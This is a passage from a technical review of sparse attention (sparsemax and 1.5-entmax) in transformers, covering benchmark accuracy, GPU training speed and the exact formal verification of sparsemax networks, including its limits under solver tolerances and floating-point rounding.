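| Direction | Sentence pairs for training | Softmax | α = 1.5 | Learned α |
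|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 200,000 | 29.79 | 29.83 | 29.90 |
| Japanese to English | 300,000 | 21.57 | 22.13 | 21.74 |
| Romanian to English | 600,000 | 32.70 | 33.10 | 32.89 |
| English to German | 4.5 million | 26.02 | 25.89 | 26.93 |

The 1.5-entmax model scores from 0.13 BLEU points below softmax to 0.56 above it, and the learned-α model scores 0.11 to 0.91 above it. Correia and colleagues give one score per model with no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise. Sparse attention did not clearly lower BLEU in any of the four translation directions.

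The comparison includes no model with α fixed at 2 (sparsemax). The learned-α model comes closest, since some of its encoder heads learned values near 2, but many of its other heads stayed dense. Correia and colleagues take this mixture as a sign that an entirely sparse transformer may be suboptimal. A transformer that uses sparsemax everywhere, as exact verification requires, is the most extreme case of such a model.

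### Pretrained text encoders

In *ADASPLASH*, Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins (2025) compare softmax, 1.5-entmax and sparsemax in transformers. They took two pretrained models that turn text into vectors, RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) and ModernBERT-base (149 million), and trained each further on 2 billion tokens of web text. In the sparse versions, α rose gradually from 1.01 to its target over the first billion tokens. The sparse models therefore started from weights learned with softmax.

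The first test was document search. After fine-tuning, each model ranked documents from four collections. The scores (nDCG@10, out of 100) measure how well each model ordered its top ten results.

| Model | Attention | SciFact | NFCorpus | FiQA | TREC-COVID | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | softmax | 51.7 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 60.1 | 40.7 |
| RoBERTa | α = 1.5 | 50.8 | 24.2 | 27.6 | 71.0 | 43.4 |
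| RoBERTa | α = 2 | 52.2 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 65.5 | 41.8 |
| ModernBERT | softmax | 57.7 | 22.4 | 25.7 | 67.6 | 43.4 |
| ModernBERT | α = 1.5 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 29.6 | 75.2 | 47.2 |
| ModernBERT | α = 2 | 58.0 | 25.4 | 29.3 | 71.1 | 46.0 |

In both models, the mean for sparsemax is higher than for softmax but lower than for 1.5-entmax. RoBERTa's gain from sparsemax depends on TREC-COVID, a collection with only 50 queries. Without it, the RoBERTa means are 34.2 for softmax and 33.9 for sparsemax. ModernBERT gains from sparsemax on every collection. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that sparsemax scores lower than 1.5-entmax because its greater sparsity may exclude relevant information.

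On GLUE, a set of short sentence-understanding tasks, RoBERTa averaged 83.9 with both softmax and 1.5-entmax, and 83.0 with sparsemax. Sparsemax scored below softmax on seven of the eight tasks. Its largest loss was 3.0 points, on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and its only gain was 1.4 points, on recognising paraphrases. The inputs had at most 128 tokens, which is closer to the sizes that exact verifiers can handle than the long documents on which sparse attention tends to get its best results.

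Neither encoder would be ready for an exact verifier, even at α = 2. The sparse versions of ModernBERT keep softmax in the layers that attend only to a local window of text, so they still contain exponentials. RoBERTa uses entmax in every attention layer, but its feed-forward layers use GELU, which rules out an MIQCP. Replacing these parts could reduce accuracy further, which the scores do not reflect.

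A third experiment used RoBERTa, with α = 1.5 only, to predict which articles of the human rights convention were allegedly violated in a court case, from up to 8,192 tokens of text. The sparse model scored higher at 1,024 tokens (an F1 score of 75.5 against 74.4) and 2,048 (76.4 against 75.1), almost the same at 4,096, and lower at 8,192 (78.6 against 79.2).

### Language models

Gonçalves and colleagues trained two 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, a text generation model, from scratch on 10 billion tokens, one with softmax and one with 1.5-entmax. The two performed practically equally. Validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in unseen text, was 3.283 with softmax and 3.263 with 1.5-entmax. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, was 30.4% with softmax and 30.6% with 1.5-entmax. The researchers did not train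 a sparsemax version.

In follow-up work on AdaSplash-2, Gonçalves and colleagues trained larger models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens, using the architecture of Meta's LLaMA 3. They found that the benefit of 1.5-entmax depends on how the model represents token order. The usual scheme, rotary encoding (RoPE), rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. They compared it with NAPE, in which half of the attention heads get no position information and the other half subtract from each score a penalty that grows with distance. The table gives average scores on short-context question answering, on RULER (a set of long-text retrieval and tracking tasks) and on HELMET's in-context learning tasks, where the model has to learn a classification from examples in its input.

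| Positions | Attention | Short tasks, 350M | Short tasks, 1B | RULER, 4K tokens | RULER, 32K tokens | HELMET, 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | softmax | 47.3 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 27.3 | 38.2 |
| RoPE | α = 1.5 | 47.7 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 23.4 | 39.3 |
| NAPE | softmax | 47.1 | 53.0 | 48.1 | 36.8 | 46.1 |
| NAPE | α = 1.5 | 48.1 | 53.1 | 54.7 | 39.4 | 62.2 |

With NAPE, entmax is ahead in every column, by 16 points on HELMET. With RoPE, it is behind on RULER and on the short tasks at 1 billion parameters. The 1.3-point deficit on the short tasks is an exception to Gonçalves and colleagues' description of entmax as on par or better across the board on those tasks. A verifier can handle either scheme without extra work, because RoPE's rotation is a constant matrix for each position and NAPE's distance penalty is a constant added to the score.

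Vasylenko and colleagues also obtained their long-context gains from entmax with α = 1.5. Duarte and colleagues' page-skipping method speeds up generation in a model that already uses entmax, so its perfect passkey retrieval does not show whether training with entmax reduces accuracy.

The evidence for a language model at α = 2 (sparsemax) comes from *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, a single-author preprint. Its GPT-2-scale model had a validation loss of 3.1340 with softmax and 3.1973 with sparsemax. The sparsemax loss rose to 3.2056 after fine-tuning removed layer normalisation.

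| Model | Validation loss | Perplexity | Increase in loss over softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.1340 | 23.0 | |
| Sparsemax | 3.1973 | 24.5 | 0.0633 |
| Sparsemax, layer normalisation removed | 3.2056 | 24.7 | 0.0716 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 23 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely tokens. The sparsemax model has about 6.5% higher perplexity than the softmax model, so it gives the correct next token about 6% less probability on (geometric) average. Removing layer normalisation as well increases perplexity by only about an eighth as much as sparsemax does.

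In the GPT-2 experiment, 1.5-entmax lowered the loss by 0.020, about a third as much as sparsemax raised it. The two experiments can't be combined to rank all the models, because the absolute losses depend on the text and the training procedure. A user who needs proofs may accept a 6.5% increase in perplexity, but one preprint is weak evidence that the increase would stay this small in a larger model.

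### Why training may favour a smaller α

Gradient descent adjusts each attention score according to how a change in that score would affect the loss. This gradient passes through the Jacobian of the attention map, so a position whose column in the Jacobian is zero gets no gradient from that attention row. The table gives the slope of each weight with respect to its own score for the example vector (1.2, 0.8, 0.3, −0.5).

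| Position | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the third position holds the word the model needs. With softmax or 1.5-entmax, the gradient raises its score. With sparsemax, the loss would be the same whether this score were 0.3 or 0.2, so the score receives no gradient through this row. One-hot rows pass no gradient to any of their scores under either sparsemax or 1.5-entmax, but a 1.5-entmax row becomes one-hot only when the top score leads the next by twice as much as sparsemax requires.

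A gradient step on the scores of a sparsemax row can't bring an excluded position back, whatever the loss. Each column of the Jacobian sums to zero, so the step leaves the total score of the supported positions unchanged. The threshold formula, applied to the old support, therefore gives the same value as before. The true threshold is the maximum of this formula over all sets of positions, so it can rise but not fall, and the step doesn't change the excluded scores. With 1.5-entmax, the threshold can fall, for example when the step shifts weight away from the top position, and excluded positions can then re-enter the support.

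An excluded score can still change during training, because all rows share the matrices that produce queries and keys, and other rows and inputs update those matrices. How often a model has to rely on this depends on how sparse its rows are at the start. If a row has 100 scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1, sparsemax gives weight to about 3 positions and 1.5-entmax to about 10. Smaller initial scores would make both maps denser.

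The sparsemax gradient is strong among supported positions, but it ignores how large their weights are. Peters and colleagues point out that the Jacobian is the same for weights of (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), so a sparsemax row responds equally to a small change in the scores whether its weight is almost all on one position or evenly split between two.

The experiments only partly fit this account. Correia and colleagues suggest that most of the heads they tracked lowered their α early in training because dense attention helps while the network is still uncertain. Gradually increasing α in the AdaSplash experiments similarly lets the model learn where to attend before sparsemax cuts positions off. The inflection drop and the higher loss of the GPT-2-scale model would be expected if missing gradients hurt training.

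In other experiments, sparsemax attention matched softmax on natural language inference, improved inflection when data were scarce, and beat softmax on search in ModernBERT. Where sparsemax did worse, missing gradients may be the cause, but a model that ignores most positions may also lose useful information however well it trains. Training the same model twice, once with sparsemax from the start and once with a gradual change from softmax to sparsemax, would help separate these explanations. If missing gradients are the problem, the gradual version should recover most of the lost accuracy.

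### Training speed on GPUs

Softmax is easy to compute on a graphics processor because its normalising sum needs only a single pass over the scores. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, takes advantage of this by handling attention in blocks that fit into the chip's small, fast memory, so it never stores the full n-by-n table. Entmax must find a threshold before it can compute any weight, which usually takes several passes.

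Entmax slowed training only a little on short sentences. Peters and colleagues trained their recurrent translation model at 14,500 target words per second with softmax, 13,000 with the exact 1.5-entmax algorithm and 10,500 with bisection. Correia and colleagues report that their transformer trained at 90% of softmax speed with 1.5-entmax and at 75% with learned α.

The older methods are much less efficient on longer inputs. The table gives the time and memory that Gonçalves and colleagues measured for one training step of GPT-2 with a context of 1,024 tokens.

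| Attention | Seconds per step | Peak memory per GPU (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, FlashAttention-2 | 0.98 | 52.5 |
| 1.5-entmax, AdaSplash | 1.03 | 52.5 |
| 1.5-entmax, sorting | 3.61 | 73.8 |
| 1.5-entmax, bisection | 7.78 | 77.6 |

AdaSplash closes most of the gap in three ways. First, it replaces most bisection steps with Halley's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the total weight to approach the threshold faster. It returns to bisection whenever a Halley step would leave the interval known to contain the threshold. At α = 1.5, it reaches machine precision in 3 iterations instead of 23. Second, it recomputes scores block by block instead of storing them. Third, it can record which blocks contain only zero weights and skip them when computing outputs and gradients. For RoBERTa on legal documents of 8,192 tokens, an epoch took about 36 minutes with FlashAttention-2, 38 minutes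 with AdaSplash and more than four hours with bisection.

Gonçalves and colleagues found that AdaSplash-2 is at least as fast as FlashAttention-2, which computes softmax attention, once more than about 60% of the blocks are empty, and more than twice as fast when nearly all of them are. A block covers 64 queries and 64 keys, and a single positive weight among its 4,096 entries prevents the program from skipping it. The forward pass is slower at moderate lengths because computing the threshold takes extra passes over the keys. The backward pass offsets this because gradients exist only where weights are positive.

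The timings for trained models all use α = 1.5. Sparsemax (α = 2) could plausibly run faster, since 99% of the weights were zero at α = 2 in the ModernBERT layers that use entmax, compared with 95% at α = 1.5. The speedup would depend on whether the additional zeros fill whole blocks.

For verification, it also matters whether the fast code computes the same function as the encoding. AdaSplash-2 shifts the scores so that the highest is 1, which puts the threshold between 0 and 1. It then rounds the non-negative scores down to multiples of 1/8, counts how many fall on each multiple, and estimates the threshold from these counts. The estimate is never above the true threshold and at most 1/8 below it. For α above 1.5 and up to 2, AdaSplash-2 refines the estimate with Newton's method, which follows the slope of the total weight to the point where the total would equal 1.

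In the worked vector, the shifted scores are (1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.7). Rounding the first three to 0.875, 0.5 and 0 gives an estimated sparsemax threshold of 0.1875, but the true threshold is 0.3. At 0.1875, the unrounded scores have a total weight of 0.8125 + 0.4125 = 1.225, which is 0.225 above the required total of 1. The total falls by 2 per unit increase in the threshold, so the Newton step adds 0.225/2 = 0.1125 to the estimate, which gives exactly 0.3.

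The step is exact because the total weight under sparsemax is piecewise linear in the threshold, and no score lies between 0.1875 and 0.3. If one did, the step would stop short of the true threshold, and the program would need another step. AdaSplash-2 runs a fixed number of steps, so the weights in some rows may differ slightly from those of ideal sparsemax. A developer who wants the deployed network to match the encoding can run the iteration until the support stops changing, which takes finitely many steps for sparsemax.

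## Models that have been verified exactly, and what the proofs cover

There appear to be only two published works on exact verification of networks with sparsemax attention, and none for 1.5-entmax. Liao and colleagues verified small transformers that predict when a car will leave its lane, and *Towards Verifiable Transformers* contains proofs about circuits in language models. Curry and colleagues also used sparsemax in their auction networks, but to divide items among bidders. Bollig writes that researchers have so far addressed transformer verification in general only sparingly.

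### A lane-departure warning network

A lane-departure warning system alerts a driver, or the software that monitors an automated car, when the car is about to leave its lane. Liao and colleagues took their data from High-D, a set of drone recordings of highway traffic. Each input covers one second of driving in ten time steps, each with 14 features: two for whether there is a lane to the left and to the right, one for the distance from the lane centre, four for velocities and accelerations, and seven for the time to collision with surrounding vehicles. The network predicts whether the car will depart to the left, to the right or not at all, and how soon, up to one second ahead. A predicted time counts as correct if it is within 0.1 seconds of the true one.

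Each time step is one token. The transformer has two attention heads with queries, keys and values of length 4, followed by a ReLU block of width 8. For comparison, Liao and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons, which replace the attention block with a second ReLU block of width 16 and have a similar number of parameters. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, for networks with the linear form of layer normalisation.

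| Network | Direction, one layer | Timing, one layer | Direction, two layers | Timing, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax transformer | 98.31 | 88.46 | 98.52 | 91.39 |
| Softmax transformer | 97.95 | 87.56 | 98.61 | 91.52 |
| ReLU perceptron | 97.46 | 83.55 | 97.89 | 85.04 |

Liao and colleagues also trained versions with standard normalisation and with none. Across the three variants, the one-layer sparsemax models beat softmax in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth, but softmax won five of six with two layers. Direction accuracy never differs by more than 0.36 points. These are the best results for each network, not averages over training runs, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. On this task, sparsemax loses little or no accuracy. The perceptrons lose more, especially on timing.

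### Searching outwards from the input

The verifier looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the network predict a different direction. Liao and colleagues verified one-layer networks and let only the last of the ten time steps vary, with its two yes-or-no features fixed, so 12 numbers could change. In the comparisons with perceptrons, they measured a change by adding up the absolute changes to all the features. Even this restricted problem has about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints, 400 constraints for maxima and absolute values, and 2,500 binary variables. Liao and colleagues solved it with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on 18 threads of a desktop processor.

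Giving Gurobi the whole perturbation region at once was slow. Liao and colleagues instead divided the region into shells around the original input and searched them from the inside out:

1. Choose a step size, such as 0.01, and search for a counterexample at a distance between 0 and 0.01.
2. If the solver proves that this shell contains none, search between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on.
3. If the solver finds the nearest counterexample in a shell, stop. It is also the nearest one overall, because all the shells inside it are empty.
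4. If every shell out to the chosen radius ε is empty, the network is robust at ε.
5. If time runs out, report what is known so far. If the solver has found no counterexample, the inner edge of the current shell is a proven lower bound on the distance. If it has found one but has not shown that it is the nearest, report it together with the remaining gap.

The benefit comes from tighter bounds. In the shell that ends at 0.01, no feature can change by more than 0.01, so the score boxes and big-M constants are much smaller than for a radius of 0.05. Counterexamples often lie close to the original input, and when one does, the solver never needs the larger boxes. Requiring the change to be at least as large as the shell's inner edge avoids repeated work but isn't needed for correctness.

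Liao and colleagues tested this search and the interval bounds on attention weights using five random inputs, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of about an hour per input.

| Method | Mean time (s) | Fastest input (s) | Slowest input (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,367 | 90 | 3,602 |
| Interval bounds, except through sparsemax | 1,704 | 330 | 3,605 |
| Interval bounds, including through sparsemax | 950 | 127 | 2,937 |
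| Shells of 0.001 | 756 | 7 | 3,610 |
| Shells of 0.005 | 278 | 15 | 1,277 |
| Shells of 0.01 | 794 | 51 | 1,557 |
| All interval bounds, shells of 0.001 | 853 | 5 | 3,609 |
| All interval bounds, shells of 0.005 | 297 | 8 | 1,413 |
| All interval bounds, shells of 0.01 | 223 | 60 | 644 |

The best combination is about ten times faster than the plain encoding and explores about 495,000 branching nodes per input instead of 9.3 million. The true speedup may be larger, because the plain encoding ran out of time on at least two of the five inputs. But Liao and colleagues picked the best of several settings on the same five inputs, which biases the measured speedup upward. The results are also noisy with only five inputs. Adding the interval bounds made the mean slightly worse with shells of 0.005, but made the search more than three times faster with shells of 0.01.

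Thin shells are quick when a counterexample is very close but slow otherwise, because each shell is a new optimisation problem. After an hour with shells of 0.001, the solver had ruled out counterexamples for one input only up to a distance of 0.005, and the input was still undecided. With shells of 0.005 or 0.01, it found the exact answer for the same input.

### Transformers against perceptrons

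Liao and colleagues used the fastest setting to compare the sparsemax transformer with the ReLU perceptron on 60 random inputs that both networks classified correctly. The perceptron has no products of variables, so its verification problem is a MILP. With changes of up to 0.03 allowed, the transformer's nearest counterexample was farther away than the perceptron's on 26 inputs and closer on 32, and they tied on 2. This is no evidence of a difference, because a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time if each network were equally likely to have the farther counterexample on any input.

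In a second test, they trained five transformers and five perceptrons and verified each on 20 inputs at a radius of 0.01. The perceptrons were robust on all 100 inputs. The transformers were robust on 69, and on the other 31 the nearest counterexample was 0.0041 away on average. This is stronger evidence than the first test because it covers several trained networks and the gap is large. The two results are compatible because the first test counts which network is more robust at any distance up to 0.03, while the second counts only failures within 0.01 of the input. A transformer can fail close to some inputs and still be more robust than the perceptron on others.

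Liao and colleagues verified no softmax transformer, so their results can't show whether the transformers most people use are more robust, which is the question in the paper's title. The results also can't show why the sparsemax models did worse. The cause may be attention itself, which multiplies quantities that both vary with the input, or sparsemax, which reacts more sharply than softmax to small changes in the scores, or both. Tests on image tasks had suggested that transformers are generally more robust than other networks, and Liao and colleagues present their finding as a counterexample.

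Comparison with a softmax transformer of the same size would help to separate these explanations, even without an exact verifier for it. An attack that finds a counterexample gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, and an incomplete verifier gives a lower bound. The softmax model would be less robust if attacks found counterexamples closer than the exact sparsemax distances, and more robust if the verifier's lower bounds exceeded those distances.

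The proofs also cover only the predicted direction, not the predicted time, and only errors in one time step, whereas a faulty sensor could corrupt all ten. Letting every token vary would add many more bilinear terms. The networks have about 1,600 neurons, and all the inputs come from one dataset. Liao and colleagues point out that their method needs the correct label for each input, so a developer can use it before deployment but not in a moving car.

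### Circuits in a very small language model

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* is about explaining what part of a network does, and only one of the properties it considers resembles local robustness. Each proof is about a circuit, which is a selection of the network's components and the connections (edges) between them, with all other contributions set to zero. The smaller experiments use a text model with about 8,000 parameters and a 32-token vocabulary. It learned to close quotations and brackets with the matching type of mark. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The quote circuit has three edges, and the bracket circuit has six.

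An SMT solver proved four properties of both circuits:

- On every input, the circuit chooses the same closing token as a short symbolic program.
- Inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter for the task get the same choice.
- For every edge, there is some input on which deleting the edge changes the choice.
- The choice stays the same if each coordinate of the final internal vector, from which the model computes its output, changes by up to 0.01.

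These circuits contain sparsemax attention, including the products of queries and keys, so this is a second case of exact encoding. However, it tests the encoding less than the lane-departure study does, because no proof covers a range of attention scores passing through sparsemax. The first three properties range over a list of 128 inputs, and each input fixes every attention score. Only the fourth covers a continuous region, and that region lies after the last attention layer. The paper notes that running the circuit on all 128 inputs would have been enough for the first property.

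The "unknown" results that BandNorm caused concern the fourth property. The first trained model passed at a radius of 0.01, but half of the inputs on each task were undecided for a second model with the same intended design. A retrained model without normalisation passed at every radius tested, from 0.001 to 0.01. Whether a BandNorm model could be proved robust therefore depended on the training run.

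Without normalisation, this check needs no solver. Let u_y be the output vector for the chosen token and u_t the one for its competitor. If no coordinate of the final internal vector changes by more than ε, the lead of y over t can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of u_y − u_t, and some perturbation shrinks it by exactly that much. The largest safe radius is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{\text{lead of } y \text{ over } t}{\|u_y - u_t\|_1}$$

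For example, if the lead is 0.3 and the absolute entries sum to 20, no change below 0.015 per coordinate can alter the choice.

### The circuit at GPT-2 scale

The same paper includes a proof about a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, but the proof does not exactly verify sparsemax attention at that scale.

The first plan was to find a circuit in the trained model and verify it. This plan failed before verification began because the circuits weren't reliably accurate on new prompts. In the last round, a quote circuit with 17 edges was wrong on one of 512 new prompts. A bracket circuit was right on all 512, but only because it kept all 144 heads. The products in attention would also have made an exact encoding intractable at this size.

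Changing the model worked. A search program found simple rules that decide where a head attends based on the tokens' identities and positions, and these rules replaced the learned attention in two heads. Further training adjusted only the matrices those two heads use to read and write. The final quote circuit has three edges, which run from the token vectors to the first feed-forward layer, from that layer to one of the two rule-based heads, and from that head to the output.

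For this circuit, the four properties hold on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The circuit gives the same answer as the reference program on all of them, and deleting any edge changes the answer on 640, which is every prompt of one quote type. The smallest safe radius for the final vector is about 0.0151, and the median is 0.0226. The check took 67 seconds. An earlier version, which encoded the whole circuit for a solver, took about 494 seconds to build the problem for one prompt, or roughly a week for all 1,280.

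The check is fast because the verifier has nothing to search. Once the prompt is fixed, the rule determines the attention weights, so the circuit contains no scores, sparsemax or products of two unknowns. The verifier uses exact fractions to compute the sign of each input to the activation function, which makes every remaining step affine. The heads outside the circuit still use sparsemax, but the proof doesn't involve them.

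The proof also covers only the circuit, not the full model. With both rule-based heads removed, the full model still closes the quotation correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has another way of doing the task that the proof doesn't cover. The paper makes no claims about prompts outside the list, and reports that the solver found a counterexample on a short synthetic input outside it. Installing and adjusting the rules raised perplexity from 24.67 to 25.57.

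### The argument for replacing softmax

The practical case for sparsemax is short:

1. A sparsemax transformer is accurate enough for the task.
2. It can be verified exactly.
3. Therefore it should be used instead of a softmax transformer.

The lane-departure data support the claim about accuracy for that task. For language models, the evidence is one run at GPT-2 scale with about 6.5% higher perplexity, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much the user values the proofs. A model can be accurate on ordinary inputs without being robust. Switching to sparsemax makes it possible to learn how robust the model is, but the verifier may find counterexamples, as it did for 31 of the 100 transformer inputs at a radius of 0.01.

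Exact verification has been shown for one layer and ten tokens, only one of which varies, and it takes from seconds to more than an hour per input. Nobody has shown it for a sparsemax network with several layers and a continuous set of inputs. Ataei proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always bound the worst case of a softmax head to within 1/200 of the output's range, even with two tokens, when both vary in boxes and the score between them can move by between 1.12 and 2. The same reasoning applies to sparsemax, so unless P = NP, an exact solver must take more than polynomial time on some of these problems.

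The argument also assumes, without saying so, that nobody can verify the softmax transformer well enough. This is doubtful, because incomplete verifiers already handle larger softmax models than any sparsemax model that a complete verifier has handled. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* reports results on 1,400 robustness problems from ten softmax models trained to recognise the sentiment of a text, some of them versions of TinyBERT, a compact pretrained text encoder. Like earlier verifiers, its method encloses each product in attention between planes, but it chooses or optimises the planes to suit the problem. This gave tighter results than the earlier method on most problems. Incomplete verifiers do raise false alarms, and the value of an exact verifier depends on how many. Nobody has run an incomplete verifier on the softmax lane-departure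 model, and the argument needs that comparison.

Exact answers are sometimes available for softmax too, but only for one attention head at a time. Given a list of possible replacements for each word in a sentence, Ataei's method computes the head's worst case to any accuracy. It tries each candidate for the query word and then treats the other words separately, so a ten-word sentence with five candidates per word requires only a few hundred scores, although there are 9,765,625 possible sentences.

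Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty of verifying transformers comes from softmax. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi name softmax attention as the reason transformers are harder to verify than feed-forward networks. Ataei argues that the difficulty lies in the product of a varying query with the keys. These claims are partly compatible, because Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi are concerned with how loose practical bounds are, and Ataei's proof is about worst cases that no fast method can handle. But a sparsemax transformer keeps the query–key product, so if Ataei is right, replacing softmax leaves the larger obstacle in place.

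Even if a sparsemax transformer can be verified and the softmax one can't, sparsemax isn't necessarily the best substitute. The ReLU perceptron in the lane-departure study is even easier to verify, and it was robust on every input in the second test. Its accuracy is lower than the one-layer sparsemax model's by 0.85 points on direction and 4.9 points on timing. A developer who cares mainly about direction could use the argument for sparsemax to justify dropping attention altogether.

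### Why a proof does not carry over to softmax

A proof about the sparsemax version of a network does not carry over to the softmax version, because the two are different functions even with identical matrices. Suppose there are 100 positions and the first score leads all the others by 1.2. The first position has the value 1, the others have the value −0.1, and the network predicts class A if the attention output is positive and class B otherwise. Sparsemax puts all the weight on the first position, so the output is 1 and the prediction is class A. Softmax gives that position a weight of only about 0.03, so the output is about −0.06 and the prediction is class B.

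If every score can vary by up to 0.1, the first score always leads by at least 1, so sparsemax gives the first position all the weight. The output is exactly 1, and the prediction of class A is provably robust. Softmax gives the first position a weight of about 0.03 at the original scores and at most 0.04 anywhere in this range. The other 99 positions outweigh it, and the output is about −0.06. The softmax network therefore predicts class B for every score vector the proof covers.

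The proof would also cover the softmax network if no class score ever differed by more than δ between the two networks and the sparsemax network's winning class always led by more than 2δ, because both networks would then predict the same class. But the bound δ has to hold over the whole perturbation region, so finding it requires reasoning about softmax over that region, which the switch to sparsemax was meant to avoid. Training a sparsemax network to imitate a softmax one doesn't supply the bound either, because agreement on the training examples doesn't guarantee agreement on the inputs between them.

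A proof about a copy of a circuit also holds for the circuit on a finite list of inputs if the two match on every input in the list. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* uses this for circuits that are hard to encode for a solver. A small ReLU network learns to copy the circuit's answers, and the solver compares the copy with a proposed symbolic program. For one quote circuit, the solver found a three-token input on which the program chose the wrong quote mark, although the program had been right on all the examples used to select it. When a list is short enough to check this way, a developer can usually run the softmax model itself on every input, so sparsemax offers no particular advantage.

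### Tolerances and time limits

In the lane-departure study, "exact" describes the constraints, but the solver computes with rounded numbers and accepts small violations. By default, Gurobi accepts constraint violations of up to one millionth and stops when its best solution is provably within 0.01% of the optimum. For a counterexample at a distance of 0.0041, that 0.01% is about 0.0000004, which is too small to matter in practice.

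Errors matter more when they affect a yes-or-no verdict, and a counterexample is easier to check than a verdict that none exists. A developer can run the network on the counterexample and see whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the counterexample is false and was produced by the solver's tolerance. The second verdict can't be checked this way. It depends on the solver having computed valid bounds at every node of its search, and a rounding error in one bound could make it discard a region that contains a genuine counterexample. The constant η in Liao and colleagues' encoding adds a similar risk because it removes a thin slice of the score space.

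It is possible to guard against bad bounds. At each node, the solver relaxes the problem to a linear program, for example to maximise the lead f·x of a wrong class over the right one, subject to Ax ≤ b. Suppose that each variable xᵢ lies between −Xᵢ and Xᵢ. Take any list of non-negative multipliers λ, and let r = f − Aᵀλ. Then

$$f \cdot x = \lambda \cdot Ax + r \cdot x \le \lambda \cdot b + \sum_i |r_i|\,X_i$$

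This bound holds even when the multipliers are inaccurate, though inaccuracy makes it looser. A separate program can therefore take the multipliers from the solver and evaluate the right-hand side in exact fractions. If the result is negative, no wrong class can win at that node. Ataei builds a rounding allowance of this kind into his bounds for softmax heads. For the lane-departure network, a checker would have to repeat the calculation wherever the solver abandoned a branch, and the search visits about half a million nodes per input. That is feasible for a few inputs, but Liao and colleagues don't describe such a check.

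A time limit weakens completeness more visibly. The solver still gives a correct partial answer, usually a radius up to which the network is robust. In the 60-input comparison, Liao and colleagues reported this lower bound for inputs that took more than an hour. They made sure that the transformer had already beaten the perceptron in each case, so more time could not have changed the count of 26 to 32. However, any average distance would be too low for the transformer. On larger networks, more inputs would reach the time limit, and if most did, the verifier would be incomplete in practice.

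### From real numbers to floating point

SMT solvers can work in exact fractions, which removes solver tolerance, but a second gap remains because the network itself rounds when it runs. A verifier can copy the trained parameters without error, since every 32-bit number is a fraction, but the computer rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 0 from left to right, because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors order additions for speed, and the order can differ between machines.

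*Towards Verifiable Transformers* limits its claims to the exact-fraction version of each circuit. On particular inputs, the GPT-2-scale circuit's output scores computed in exact fractions differed from those of the running program by at most about 0.00000001, but the paper lists this difference as measured, not proved. Merging the normalisation layers into their neighbours leaves the model unchanged in real arithmetic, yet the paper's first comparison in a 16-bit format showed large differences. When the merge was done in 64-bit arithmetic and the comparison in 32-bit, the largest difference in any output score was 0.000066. A developer who proves something about the real-number model and then deploys it in 16 bits may therefore be running a noticeably different function.

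*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* notes that few verifiers in the wider field account rigorously for rounding. Some do so by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the true value. These tools propagate bounds and are incomplete on their own. To become complete, they usually call a MILP solver, which may reintroduce rounding errors.

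A proof can allow for rounding by including a margin, δ. The verifier checks whether any other class can score higher than the right one or come within δ of it. If none can, and rounding never changes the gap between their scores by δ or more, the running network also gives the right answer. Standard error analysis bounds the rounding error. For a dot product of 64 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, with all factors between −1 and 1, the worst-case error is about 0.00024. For the four-term products in the lane-departure network, it is about 0.000001. Later layers can enlarge these errors, so the analysis has to follow them to the output.

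Sparsemax weights do not jump when rounding changes the support, and an error of δ in each score moves no weight by more than 2δ. Argmax and top-k attention weights can jump when scores are nearly tied, so no small margin would cover a rounding error there.
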